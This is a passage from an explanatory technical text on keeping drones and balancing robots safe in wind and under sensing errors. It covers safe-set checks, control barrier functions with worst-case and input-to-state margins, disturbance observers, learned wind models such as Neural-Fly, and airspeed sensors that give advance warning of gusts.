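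Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, faced the same shortage of data with model ships in waves. They measured the smallest and largest disturbances in their experiments, then simulated many more voyages with disturbances between those limits. If disturbances are independent and conditions stay the same, the next one falls outside the range of n earlier ones with probability 2/(n + 1). That is 18% after 10 observations and 2% after 99. Simulating more voyages does not reduce this probability, because they all use the same range.

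In the third experiment, a lighter quadrotor flew slowly up and down under a bound of 2 m/s², which was ample for the model's ordinary errors. After about 45 seconds, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The quadrotor had to use some of its control authority to stay level and in place against the sideways air, and this affected its vertical motion like an extra force. The height model had no term for any of this, but the check needed only the difference between the predicted and measured accelerations.

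With the check running, the safe policy took over when the vehicle approached the floor, and the vehicle avoided the moving air for the rest of the flight. Without the check, the vehicle followed its target down and struck the ground several times, and did so again when the target path re-entered the moving air. There was only one flight with the check and one without, so the comparison shows that the method can work but not how often.

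### Would a sudden gust give warning?

Conditions in the laboratory were favourable. External motion-capture cameras measured the vehicle's position, and its motion was simple enough to model with two variables. Outdoors, noisier position measurements would make the acceleration, and therefore the disturbance, harder to estimate.

The fan also made the task easier because its effect grew gradually towards the floor. Suppose the disturbance increases by 3 m/s² for every metre of descent and the vehicle descends at 0.5 m/s. The disturbance then takes 0.6 seconds to grow from 1.1 m/s², where a threshold of 0.8 would trigger the safe policy, to the bound of 2 m/s². Fisac and colleagues prove more generally that a disturbance inside the bound stays there for at least a certain time. That time depends on how far the disturbance is from the edge, how fast the vehicle can move and how sharply the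 disturbance and the bound can change from one state to the next.

This proof assumes that the disturbance depends only on the vehicle's state. A gust can change the disturbance while the vehicle hovers in one place, and then there is no minimum warning time. Fisac and colleagues suggest giving recent data more weight when conditions change slowly, but this does not cover gusts, which change conditions quickly.

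The vehicle would still detect the gust once it started to sink. Let the vehicle hover with A = 5 m/s² as before, and let a downward push of G begin suddenly. If the normal controller leaves the thrust unchanged for T seconds before the safe policy applies full thrust, the vehicle loses a height of

G T² A/(2(A − G))

before it stops sinking.

| Push G (m/s²) | Height lost, T = 0.1 s | Height lost, T = 0.3 s | Height lost, T = 0.5 s |
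|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 m | 0.34 m | 0.94 m |
| 4 | 0.10 m | 0.90 m | 2.5 m |
| 4.5 | 0.23 m | 2.0 m | 5.6 m |

These figures are pessimistic because a normal controller would usually react to some of the sinking. They show why a retreat that succeeds at 2 metres can fail at half a metre. A push of 5 m/s² or more would bring the vehicle down from any height if it lasted long enough.

A long period of calm can increase T, because the Gaussian process combines new readings with old ones as if all of them described the same unchanging air. Suppose it has 100 readings from one height, with an average of zero and a scatter of 1 m/s². Three new readings of 4 m/s² then shift the estimate by more than its standard deviation. If it has 400 calm readings instead, it takes six new readings of 4 m/s² to do so.

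With the fan, the quadrotor could also climb to heights where the bound still held and the safe policy could rely on its calculations. A gust that filled the room would make the bound wrong at every height and every level of V, so the theorem that protected the higher levels would no longer apply. The safe policy would probably still command full thrust, which is the right response to sinking, but there would be no guarantee that full thrust was enough.

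### Updating the safe set faster

Retreating keeps the vehicle safe but stops it from doing its job in the wind. If it could recompute its safe set quickly, it might be able to continue. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Rai, Meier and Shih (2020) start with a conservative safe set and update it as the robot learns how it moves. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) report that earlier methods of learning and updating the analysis could handle only about two variables. The team made the updates at least ten times faster and tested them on simulated quadrotors with up to ten variables.

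In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested a real quadrotor in a narrow passage with a fan inside. Their program improves the existing value function instead of starting again. With four state variables, it made two to five updates a second on a powerful desktop computer. The quadrotor got through in 9 of 10 trials. A version that assumed still air failed every time because the wind pushed the quadrotor into the wall.

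Tonkens and colleagues, however, simulated a flow sensor and worked out the disturbance bounds for different fan speeds in advance, so the program did not have to detect the wind itself. The fan would be a sensing gap for a drone with no flow sensor, and the experiment shows what closing that gap could achieve with a perfect sensor. The one failure may have been due to uneven airflow, which a single wind reading would not describe well.

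A sensor that works correctly can still be too slow. Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, simulated a drone flying among tall buildings, with wind that grew stronger towards the ground. The drone measured the disturbance 4 times a second and adjusted its controls 40 times a second. One method always used the safe set for the disturbance it had just measured, and it broke the safety limits in 48 of 50 flights. Assuming the worst wind everywhere prevented all violations, but the drone often stayed in its starting area.

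Tonkens and colleagues' method uses the latest reading and assumes that the wind will keep strengthening at the fastest rate measured recently. The drone must always be able to return to a refuge, such as the open sky above the buildings, before the wind reaches its assumed maximum. If that maximum is 4 m/s² and the present disturbance is 1 m/s², growing by 0.5 m/s² each second, the drone has 6 seconds. The method broke the limits in 2% of the simulated flights and came closer to its goals on average than either alternative. When a neural network was used to approximate the value function, which allows for more variables, the share of flights that broke the limits rose to 34%, largely because of errors in the approximation.

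They also flew small real drones among stacked boxes. The drone that relied on its latest reading crashed in 4 of 5 trials, while the one using the new method stayed safe in all 5. Real gusts upset the small drones too much, so the researchers simulated wind by adding false disturbances to the position data. The method assumes a known limit on how sharply the wind can change from place to place. A drone hovering in calm air measures almost no growth in the wind, so the method gives it a long time to return. A gust that arrives a moment later can take away most of that time.

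## A two-wheeled balancing robot: designing for the worst disturbance in a stated range

When a gust comes without warning, a robot has no time to measure the wind and compute a new safe set. Designers can instead choose a disturbance bound in advance and have the robot always keep enough margin for the worst disturbance within it. Many build this margin into the robot's commands with control barrier functions. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Control Barrier Functions* a test of the method on a two-wheeled balancing robot made from the chassis and motors of a Ninebot Segway with new electronics.

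The robot is an inverted pendulum on wheels. It had to keep its tilt within 15 degrees (π/12 radians) of upright, and its motors could use at most 15 volts in either direction. In one test, the desired tilt swung back and forth beyond the limit. The robot stayed within the limit when a safety filter was running and exceeded it when the filter was off. In another test, somebody kicked the robot, and it stayed upright with the filter but fell over without it.

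Ames and colleagues don't give a disturbance bound or the strength of the kick. The test therefore shows that a filter can help a robot survive a kick, but not which kicks it would survive.

### How a barrier function corrects commands

A control barrier function, h, is a function of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In every state, the controller must have at least one command available for which

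rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

where a is a positive constant. (The general definition replaces a × h with any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.) The robot may approach the edge quickly while h is large but must slow down as h shrinks. Under this condition h never falls faster than e^(−at), so it never reaches zero. If something pushes the robot outside the safe set, h is negative and the same condition requires it to rise again.

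A theorem by Nagumo from the 1940s requires only that h does not fall at the edge. Extending the condition to the interior lets the filter make small corrections early instead of a large one at the last moment.

The pendulum from the first section shows what these corrections look like. In still air, its 4-newton-metre motor can save it from falling to the right as long as z, the combination of lean and angular speed, is below 0.20. A suitable barrier function is therefore h = 0.20 − z, with a mirror image for falls to the left. Since z changes at a rate of √10 × (z + u/20), choosing a = √10 per second turns the condition into

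z + u/20 ≤ 0.20 − z, or u ≤ 4 − 40z

At z = 0.05, the motor may push the stick further to the right with up to 2 newton-metres. At 0.10, it must not push to the right at all. At 0.15, it must push back with at least 2 newton-metres, and at 0.20, it must push back with its full 4 newton-metres.

At every control step, the filter selects the command that is closest to the task program's command and satisfies the condition. With one motor, it only has to lower the torque to the limit when the requested torque is higher. With several motors, it minimises the sum of the squared changes to their commands. This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly because the condition is linear in the commands. The Segway's small onboard computer needed 0.4 milliseconds on average.

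Finding h is usually harder than using it. The function h = π/12 − tilt would not work for the Segway, because a robot within 15 degrees of upright may already be tipping too fast for its motors to stop it. Ames and colleagues instead computed the safe set with the same kind of grid calculation used for the quadrotor's value function, with 75 grid points each for speed, tilt and tilt rate. They then fitted a polynomial to the edge of the set.

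The pendulum example also suggests how a filter can help with a kick left out of the analysis. A kick ends before the motor can respond, and it mainly changes the angular speed. A kick of J newton-seconds to the pendulum's 2-kilogram weight increases z by J/(2√10). In still air, an upright pendulum can withstand a kick of up to 1.3 newton-seconds, while one at z = 0.15 can withstand only 0.3. A filter that slows the robot's approach to the edge therefore often leaves it better able to withstand a kick.

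### Building in the worst wind

The robust version of the condition must hold for every disturbance within the bound:

lowest rate of change of h that any disturbance within the bound can cause ≥ −a × h

With a bound of 1 newton, the pendulum's safe set ends at 0.15, so h = 0.15 − z. For a stick falling to the right, the worst wind is 1 newton to the right. The condition becomes

z + (u + 1)/20 ≤ 0.15 − z, or u ≤ 2 − 40z

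At z = 0.10, the motor must now push back with 2 newton-metres, although the still-air filter would have allowed it to do nothing.

The motor's maximum torque determines where the edge can be. If the designer left the edge at 0.20 and still allowed for 1 newton of wind, the condition would require 5 newton-metres there. The motor can supply only 4, so the function 0.20 − z would no longer be a valid barrier function.

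### When the wind exceeds the bound

Suppose that the task program keeps pushing the stick to the right as hard as the filter allows while a steady wind of F newtons blows in the same direction. Substituting u = 2 − 40z into the equation for z gives

rate of change of z = √10 × (0.10 + F/20 − z)

so z approaches 0.10 + F/20. This is exactly the edge of the safe set when F is 1, and each further newton adds 0.05. The motor must be strong enough to apply the torque that the filter commands, however. The table compares the 4-newton-metre motor with one that delivers 20, using the same filter.

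| Steady wind (newtons) | Where z settles with the 20 N·m motor | Torque needed there (N·m) | With the 4 N·m motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 4 | Settles at 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 6 | Falls |
| 3 | 0.25 | 8 | Falls |
| 4 | 0.30 | 10 | Falls |

With the stronger motor, the pendulum is what control engineers call input-to-state safe. A disturbance can push it out of its safe set, but only into a larger region around that set, whose size depends on the strength of the disturbance. A designer can calculate this region and check whether it contains anything dangerous. For example, a lean of 0.30 radians (17 degrees) is far from the 60 degrees that counts as failure.

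With the weaker motor, the pendulum falls in any steady wind above 1 newton, because the motor is already at full torque at the edge of the safe set. Every safe set that is as large as the motor allows has this problem. The designer could keep some torque in reserve by moving the edge to 0.05, and the pendulum would then settle at 0.10 in a 2-newton wind. But the resulting filter, u ≤ −40z, is identical to a worst-case filter designed for 2 newtons with an edge at 0.10. So for this pendulum, input-to-state safety has the same trade-off between wind and room to move as the worst-case design.

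The two approaches can differ on robots whose commands affect h more strongly in some states than in others. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) compares the margins the two approaches use. If one unit of command changes the rate of change of h by y, a disturbance of size d that acts like an error in the command can reduce that rate by up to d × y.

A worst-case design for disturbances up to W adds a margin of W × y to the condition. If the disturbance d exceeds W, the margin is too small by (d − W) × y. For the pendulum, y is the same in every state. On a robot where y can be very large, the shortfall has no general limit, so nobody can say how far outside the safe set the robot may go.

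Input-to-state designs use a margin of K × y² instead, where K is a constant that the designer chooses. The shortfall is then dy − Ky², which is never more than d²/(4K) whatever the value of y. However, the margin is small where y is small, so even a weak disturbance may push the robot slightly outside the safe set. Nanayakkara and colleagues add both margins together and obtain both guarantees:

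| Margin added | If d is at most W | If d exceeds W |
|---|---|---|
| W × y | Robot stays in the safe set | No general limit |
| K × y² | h stays above −d²/(4Ka) | h stays above −d²/(4Ka) |
| Both | Robot stays in the safe set | h stays above −(d − W)²/(4Ka) |

A designer can always add these margins to a valid barrier function if the motors have unlimited strength. With real motors, the guarantees hold only where the robot can carry out the commands, as the pendulum with the weaker motor shows.

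### Errors in the measured state

A push changes how the robot moves after a given command, while a measurement error makes the filter choose its command for the wrong state. Suppose the pendulum's sensors report a z that is 0.02 too low. The filter's torque limit changes by 40 newton-metres per radian, so the filter allows 0.8 newton-metres too much torque to the right. This has the same effect as 0.8 newtons of extra wind. In a real wind of 1 newton, the pendulum with the stronger motor settles at 0.19 instead of 0.15, although the wind is within its bound.

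Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, allow for such errors by adding a margin proportional to the largest expected error. Part of the margin also grows with the size of the command, because a command's effect depends on the state and so is also uncertain. They tested the method on another modified Segway, which used a camera to estimate its position. It drove at 1 metre per second towards a wall of boxes and had to stay behind a line 2 metres from its starting point.

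Without the margin, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the real robot crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With a margin for errors of up to 0.4 metres, both stayed behind it. Cosner and colleagues set this error bound by comparing the robot's position estimates with measurements from an external motion-capture system. The margin also depends on how quickly the terms in the condition can change between neighbouring states. For some of these rates, they used the largest value found by sampling states in simulation, so they could have missed a larger value between the samples.

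In August 2025, Nanayakkara and colleagues published a method that lets the designer choose W and K without a bound on the measurement error. They convert that error into an error in the command, much as in the pendulum example, and use the two margins from the table above. The robot stays in its original safe set if the error is small enough and in an enlarged set if the error is somewhat larger, so knowing which guarantee applies still requires an error bound.

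The test used a simulated Segway with a state estimate that always placed it further inside the safe set than it really was. With an ordinary barrier function and an error setting of 0.2, the robot left the safe set. With both margins, it stayed inside. With only the squared margin, it left the original safe set even when the error was small.

In a one-variable example that started slightly outside the safe set, the 2021 method let the state grow without limit once the measurement error passed a certain size, while the new filter kept it bounded. But larger margins do not always give more protection. They can make the filter's commands change more sharply from one state to the next, so the same measurement error causes a larger error in the command.

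### Learning a barrier from an adversary

Grid calculations are practical for the Segway's three variables, but not for the dozens that describe a walking robot. In April 2026, Oh and colleagues published a method that learns a barrier function through adversarial reinforcement learning. One neural network learns to control the robot, while a second learns to choose disturbances that make the robot fail. A third estimates a safety score for each combination of state, command and disturbance. The filter allows a command only if the robot's safety score would remain at least a set fraction of its current value after the second network's disturbance. Training requires a simulator but no equations of motion.

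They first tested the method on the pendulum, with a motor of 20 newton-metres and wind of up to 2 newtons. The learned safe set was nearly as large as the one from a grid calculation, and much larger than those of two barrier functions written as formulas. For a stick passing through upright, the two formulas certify angular speeds of up to 0.5 and 1.0 radians per second. By the pendulum's equation of motion, the motor could stop a stick moving at 3.0 radians per second before it reached 60 degrees, even against the full wind.

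Each of the three filters was tested in 20 simulated runs that started near the edge of its own safe set, with the worst wind calculated against that filter. No run failed. The learned filter therefore let the pendulum move more freely without reducing safety in this test.

They also simulated a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. The adversary could push any point on the robot's torso in any direction with up to 50 newtons, and a trial counted as a failure if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Across 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% of them with the learned barrier filter, 38% with a filter that switched to a fallback at the last moment, and 16% with no filter.

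In theory, the switching filter should also have kept the robot safe, because it relies on the same kind of safety score. Oh and colleagues attribute its failures to small errors in the learned score, which matter more when the filter intervenes only at the last moment. It also alternated so abruptly between the task program and the fallback that the robot made little progress. The barrier filter made smaller corrections, and the robot kept walking.

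With no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The adversary never pushed harder than 50 newtons, so the trials give no evidence about a push of 60. Even below that limit, a trained adversary may not find the worst push. Oh and colleagues prove only that a command that passes the test against a locally optimal adversary also passes against adversaries similar to it. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the pendulum in a 1-newton wind, but it is more than most walking robots have, because their designers usually train a controller without any certificate.

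### A humanoid that was heavier than its model

In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used an input-to-state filter on TOCABI, a humanoid robot about 1.8 metres tall. The robot's mass was 96 kilograms in the computer model used to control it, but 102 kilograms on a scale.

The filter contains no masses. It assumes that each joint moves at exactly the commanded speed and treats any difference as a disturbance. Extra weight, friction and pushes all affect the filter through this difference. For a joint that is approaching the end of its range, the condition is

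commanded speed ≤ a × (distance to the limit) − s

where s is a speed margin. If the joint moves faster than commanded by d, it comes to rest at a distance of (s − d)/a from the limit. Take a = 10 per second and s = 0.1 radians per second as an illustration. The joint then stops 0.01 radians short of the limit if it follows its commands perfectly. It reaches the limit if d is 0.1 radians per second and goes 0.02 radians past it if d is 0.3.

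Lee and colleagues tested larger errors in simulation by making every part of the robot 20% heavier without correcting the controller's model. The target paths for the robot's hands were circles that passed through its torso. With no filter, the left hand went more than 5 centimetres into the torso. An ordinary barrier function prevented only about half of the collisions. The input-to-state filter prevented all of them with its largest speed margin and moderate values of a. When a was 35 per second or more, the commands became jittery near the limits and collisions returned.

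In one experiment, the real TOCABI balanced on its left foot while reaching for points beyond the range of its arms. The filter kept each hand within 62 centimetres of its shoulder, although the robot was 6% heavier than its model. A separate controller kept the robot balanced by computing joint torques that held the forces on the foot within stable limits. When Lee and colleagues left out these torques, the robot fell. The filter's barrier functions covered joint limits, collisions and reach, so TOCABI could fall without violating any of them.

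They also chose the speed margin with a tuning rule instead of deriving it from a measured bound on d. The rule is to start with cautious settings and relax them until the robot performs well enough. The resulting filter worked in their experiments, but this method does not show how large a mismatch the robot could tolerate.

### What the margin is worth and what it costs

Worst-case design is most useful against disturbances that arrive suddenly. The quadrotor above the fan had time to retreat because the moving air affected it gradually. The pendulum's robust filter needs no warning or statistics about gusts, because its margin is already in place when a gust arrives. People can also check the assumption behind the guarantee because it is a number. If measurements on a rooftop show wind forces of 1.5 newtons, the owner knows that a guarantee for forces up to 1 newton does not apply there.

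The bound is often a guess. Even when engineers measure it, as Cosner and colleagues did for their camera, the result applies only to the conditions of the measurement. The camera's errors might well exceed 0.4 metres in poor light or over a longer drive. Input-to-state safety makes the exact number less important for a robot with spare torque and some distance between its safe set and any real danger, because a slightly wrong bound leads to a slightly larger excursion. It does not help a robot whose motors are already at their limit at the edge of the safe set, or one that drives right beside a drop.

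Another objection is that robots with wide margins perform badly even in mild conditions. Nanayakkara and colleagues found this with a simulated vehicle in a corridor. With large margins and a small measurement error, it stayed near the middle instead of following its path. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a real tracked robot, which followed a winding path around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. With fixed margins, its "deviation period", which measures departure from the path, was 35.8 seconds.

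The robot did much better when a program adjusted the margins during the drive. At each step, the program took the position uncertainty reported by the robot's navigation software and sampled possible true states within that range. It then chose margins to minimize how far the robot might stray outside the safe set. The deviation period fell to 16.6 seconds, and the robot stayed safe. In simulation, the improvement was smaller, from 30.5 seconds to 26.9. With no margins, the real robot fell off the platform after 24 seconds.

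Daş and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that shrank the margins as the robot moved away from the edge of its safe set, regardless of how uncertain its position was. In simulation, this rule gave the shortest deviation period of the barrier-function methods that allowed for measurement errors. But the real robot, whose position uncertainty varied during the drive, violated the safety limits under this rule.

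The adjustable margins depend on the navigation software's estimate of its uncertainty. Daş and colleagues used a 95% confidence range, so even when the estimate is correct, the true position falls outside the range 5% of the time. If the camera tracking fails but the estimated uncertainty doesn't rise, the margins will be too small. A robot can use a similar approach for wind, with a disturbance observer that estimates the force from the robot's motion. The margin then only has to cover the error in that estimate.

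## A drone in a wind tunnel: estimating the wind from its effects

A quadrotor hovering in a steady wind has to lean into it, so its tilt indicates the wind's strength. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) cites an early method that estimated wind speed from tilt, with a typical error of about 0.6 metres per second after calibration in a wind tunnel. A drone that is manoeuvring needs a more general method, such as the comparison between predicted and measured acceleration that triggered the quadrotor's retreat from the fan. A disturbance observer uses this comparison to estimate the wind's push continuously, so the controller can cancel it and the drone can carry on.

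### From a change in speed to an estimate of the push

The simplest observer subtracts the predicted acceleration from the measured one. *Cascaded TD3-PID Hybrid Controller for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking in Wind Disturbance Environments* (2026) warns that calculating the acceleration from changes in measured speed can amplify sensor noise. If a drone reads its speed 100 times a second, an error of 0.02 metres per second in one reading becomes an acceleration error of 2 m/s², as large as the acceleration caused by a strong gust.

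Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, describe an observer that avoids this calculation. It keeps a running prediction of the drone's speed:

estimated disturbance = λ × (measured speed − predicted speed)

rate of change of predicted speed = modelled acceleration + estimated disturbance

The designer chooses λ. Combining the two equations gives

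rate of change of estimate = λ × (true disturbance − estimate)

so the estimate closes in on the truth at the rate λ.

Suppose a hovering drone's observer uses λ = 5 per second, and a steady gust begins to push the drone sideways at 2 m/s². The motor commands have not changed, so the modelled acceleration is zero. After 0.1 seconds the drone is moving at 0.20 m/s, while the observer predicts 0.04 m/s. Multiplying the gap between these speeds by λ gives an estimated acceleration from the wind of 0.79 m/s². The estimate rises to 1.26 m/s² after 0.2 seconds and 1.8 m/s² after 0.46 seconds.

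A larger λ shortens the delay, but it also multiplies every error in the measured speed:

| λ (per second) | Time to detect 90% of a sudden gust | Error in the estimate from a speed error of 0.02 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 s | 0.04 m/s² |
| 5 | 0.46 s | 0.10 m/s² |
| 20 | 0.12 s | 0.40 m/s² |
| 100 | 0.02 s | 2.0 m/s² |

The drone would gain some speed while the estimate caught up, even if its controller instantly cancelled the estimated push. The 2 m/s² gust would add 0.4 metres per second with λ = 5 and 0.1 with λ = 20.

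The delay also matters in a steady wind, because the force on a drone depends on the drone's own motion. If a drone flies in loops of 6.28 seconds and the force on it swings by 2 m/s² either way, the estimate from an observer with λ = 5 will be off by up to 0.39 m/s² on every loop.

### Learning the pattern of the force beforehand

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) at the California Institute of Technology removed much of this lag with a controller called Neural-Fly, described in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*. They split the unknown force into a part that depends on the drone's motion and a few coefficients that depend on the wind. A neural network learns the first part before the flight, and the coefficients change during the flight.

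A simplified drag law shows why this helps. Suppose the force were k × (w − v), where w is the wind speed, v is the drone's speed in the same direction and k is a constant. This equals kw × 1 + (−k) × v. The functions 1 and v are the same in every wind, and only the coefficient kw changes. When the drone turns round, v changes, so the predicted force changes without either coefficient having to be estimated again.

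Real drag on a quadrotor is more complicated, so Neural-Fly learns the functions from data. The network takes in the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands and produces four numbers. The force in each of three directions is a weighted sum of these numbers, so there are 12 coefficients. This is a form of adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts some of its own parameters while it runs.

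The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, in which the drone flew random paths for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from zero to 6.1 metres per second. For each training step, the program picked one wind speed and calculated the coefficients that best fitted one batch of data from that speed. It then adjusted the network so that the same coefficients would predict a different batch from the same speed. Training took five minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

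A drone tilts further in a stronger wind, so the network could learn to recognise each of the six winds from the tilt and memorise the force that goes with it. It would then be of little use in a seventh wind. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to identify the wind from the first network's output, and penalised the first network whenever the second could do so easily.

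During flight, the network stays fixed and a program updates the 12 coefficients 50 times a second. The program adjusts them based on both the errors in the predicted force and the drone's distance from its intended path. It also pulls them gently towards zero, which keeps them from drifting when the flight data contain little information about them.

### Results in faster wind than any in training

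The wind tunnel had 1,296 separately controlled fans. In each wind condition, the 2.6-kilogram drone flew six laps of a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall. O'Connell and colleagues compared Neural-Fly with a conventional controller that corrects for wind by slowly accumulating its position error. They also compared it with two adaptive controllers, INDI and L1, that estimate the unknown force directly, as a disturbance observer does. Finally, they tested two variants of Neural-Fly. One kept the in-flight update but had no learned network, and the other used a network trained on a smaller drone of a different make.

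| Average distance from the path (cm) | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | 8.5 m/s, varying by 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly without the network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
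| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The last three columns all include winds faster than any in the training data. Neural-Fly had the smallest error in each of them, and the network from another drone came second. But Neural-Fly's advantage over INDI shrank as conditions moved further from those it was trained on. Its error was 54% smaller than INDI's in still air, but at 12.1 metres per second, about twice the fastest training wind, its error had tripled and was only 14% smaller than INDI's.

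The drone, which was 85 centimetres wide, also flew through gates 110 centimetres wide, with a minimum clearance of about 10 centimetres. The wind in these tests was much gentler, at 3.1 metres per second, with a variation of 1.8 metres per second in one of them.

In these flights, a motion-capture system tracked the drone's position. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind of up to about 4.9 metres per second, the average error was 7.5 centimetres, roughly double the error in a similar wind in the tunnel. O'Connell and colleagues attribute the increase to the less precise position data.

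### What the stability theorem promises

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the drone's distance from its intended path shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

C₁ × model error + C₂ × measurement noise + C₃ × (c × size of the coefficients + their rate of change)

where each quantity takes its largest value over the flight, and c is the strength of the pull towards zero. The model error is the part of the force that the network can't represent even with the best coefficients. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are finite constants that depend on the network, the drone's mass and the controller's settings.

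The theorem assumes that the intended path has bounded derivatives, that the measurement noise is bounded, and that the drone follows the equations of motion with exactly the force the controller commands. The path doesn't have to keep providing information about every coefficient, a condition many earlier adaptive controllers needed for an equally strong result. The wind can change, but the bound is larger when the coefficients change faster.

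To turn this bound into a distance in centimetres, a designer needs numbers for the constants and for every error in the formula. The model error is especially hard to know in advance for a wind outside the training data. The bound also limits only the drone's eventual distance from its course, so an abrupt gust can push it further off before it recovers. The tunnel's varying wind never changed by more than 2.4 metres per second each second, while a gust that rises from 3 to 8 metres per second in a fifth of a second changes about ten times as fast.

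Staying near a path is safe only if the path keeps far enough from obstacles. In the 12.1 metre-per-second wind, Neural-Fly's error averaged 8.7 centimetres, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 centimetres (calculated from the published mean and root-mean-square errors). Errors above 10 centimetres were therefore not unusual, so 10 centimetres of clearance would not have been enough for a drone to pass through a gate reliably.

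The assumption about force also needs checking. O'Connell and colleagues leave flight near the motors' limits to future work. Their drone's maximum thrust is 2.2 times its weight, so it could hold its height while pushing sideways with a force of nearly twice its weight. That is ample against a steady wind, but a quadrotor has to tilt before it can push sideways.

*Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) accounts for the limit on how fast a drone can turn its thrust in a safety filter for a simulated 1-kilogram drone. In the tests, the drone began to turn its thrust after 0.047 seconds and then turned it at 3.05 radians per second, so a 30-degree tilt takes about 0.22 seconds, including the delay. The filter adds a margin of 0.35 metres around every obstacle and reserves another 0.15 metres before it counts any space as available for an escape.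 These distances are based on the assumption that gusts accelerate the drone by at most 1.5 m/s².

More realistic wind in testing or training may not help much if the motors limit how well a drone can respond. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, trained controllers for a hovering racing drone in simulated winds ranging from simple gusts to detailed turbulence, then tested each controller in all of them. The choice of training wind made little difference, and the controller trained on random separate gusts, which take little computation to simulate, performed best in every test. Huang found that control authority (the force and torque the motors can produce) limited how well the drone coped, rather than the realism of the wind. The ranking was the same for a 27-gram drone that was more sensitive to wind, although Huang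 recommends putting more effort into realistic wind for such drones.

Other successors have applied learned force estimates to new sources of disturbance. In *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026), one quadrotor flew directly in the turbulent wake of another. The best results came from combining a simple physical model of the wake with a neural network that corrected it. *GustPilot* (2026) put a learned navigation program on top of an INDI controller and flew a 50-gram drone through fan wind of up to 7 metres per second. In training, the program earned higher rewards with INDI than with a standard controller. The flights depended on motion capture, as Neural-Fly's indoor flights had.

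### Measuring the wind a metre ahead

An observer can't detect a gust until it moves the drone, however good the learned model is. Meere, Wisse and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Wind-Preview Model Predictive Control Using Pitot-Static Sensing for Multirotor UAVs*, addressed part of this problem with a pitot tube, a probe that measures airspeed from pressure. They mounted the 5-gram sensor on a boom in front of a 2-kilogram quadrotor and pointed it into the wind. A controller simulated the next second of flight, including the approaching gust, and chose commands to prepare the drone for it.

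As with the pendulum's upwind sensor, the warning time is the distance divided by the wind speed, so a stronger wind gives less warning:

| Average wind (m/s) | Warning from a 1-metre boom | Effect of boom length in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 s | Little effect, because the drone reacts fast enough anyway |
| 4 | 0.25 s | Best at 1.25 metres |
| 7 | 0.14 s | Best at 1.25 metres |
| 10 | 0.10 s | Little help, and unstable beyond 1 metre |

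A longer boom gives more warning but makes the drone slower to tilt. In the simulations, drones with booms longer than 2 metres could not stay in the air. When Meere and colleagues artificially limited how fast the drone could turn, the warning helped it more, as the reaction-time calculation for the pendulum would suggest.

For the indoor tests, the researchers placed a large fan behind a sheet and opened the sheet suddenly to produce a gust of about 4 metres per second. Over ten runs, the drone's typical position error was 14.4 centimetres with a standard controller. The new controller reduced it to 12.0 centimetres with the wind reading fixed at zero and to 4.8 centimetres with the real reading, so most of the improvement came from the sensor.

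Outdoors, in an average wind of 4 metres per second with gusts up to 7.5, the error along the wind fell by 54%, even though the measured wind had an error of 0.72 metres per second. The error across the wind hardly changed, because the probe works properly only within about 20 degrees of the direction it points in. The probe was also unreliable in winds below 1 metre per second. Meere and colleagues note that the method needs a stable main wind direction, which exists over open land and at sea but often not among obstructions.

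Sensors without a boom can be smaller, but they detect a gust only when it arrives. *Airflow Source Seeking on Small Quadrotors Using a Single Flow Sensor* (2026) reports that one such sensor could reliably detect the direction of air moving at 0.2 to 1.2 metres per second, far slower than the gusts in Meere and colleagues' tests.

### Putting the estimate into a safety filter

The estimate can help keep a drone on its path, and a safety filter can also use it to decide how far the robot may go. In *Robust Integrated Planning and Control for Quadrotors in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the controller replaces the unknown disturbance in its model with the observer's estimate when it plans a path around obstacles. Guaranteeing safety also requires limits on how wrong the estimate could be now and how much the disturbance could change before the robot is out of danger.

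Suppose the wind can push on the pendulum with the 4-newton-metre motor with up to 2 newtons from either side. If the controller knows that the wind is blowing steadily to the right at full strength, it can let the stick lean into the wind until z, the combination of lean and angular speed, is −0.30 instead of −0.10. At that lean, the stick needs the wind to help hold it up, so it could fall if the wind drops or reverses.

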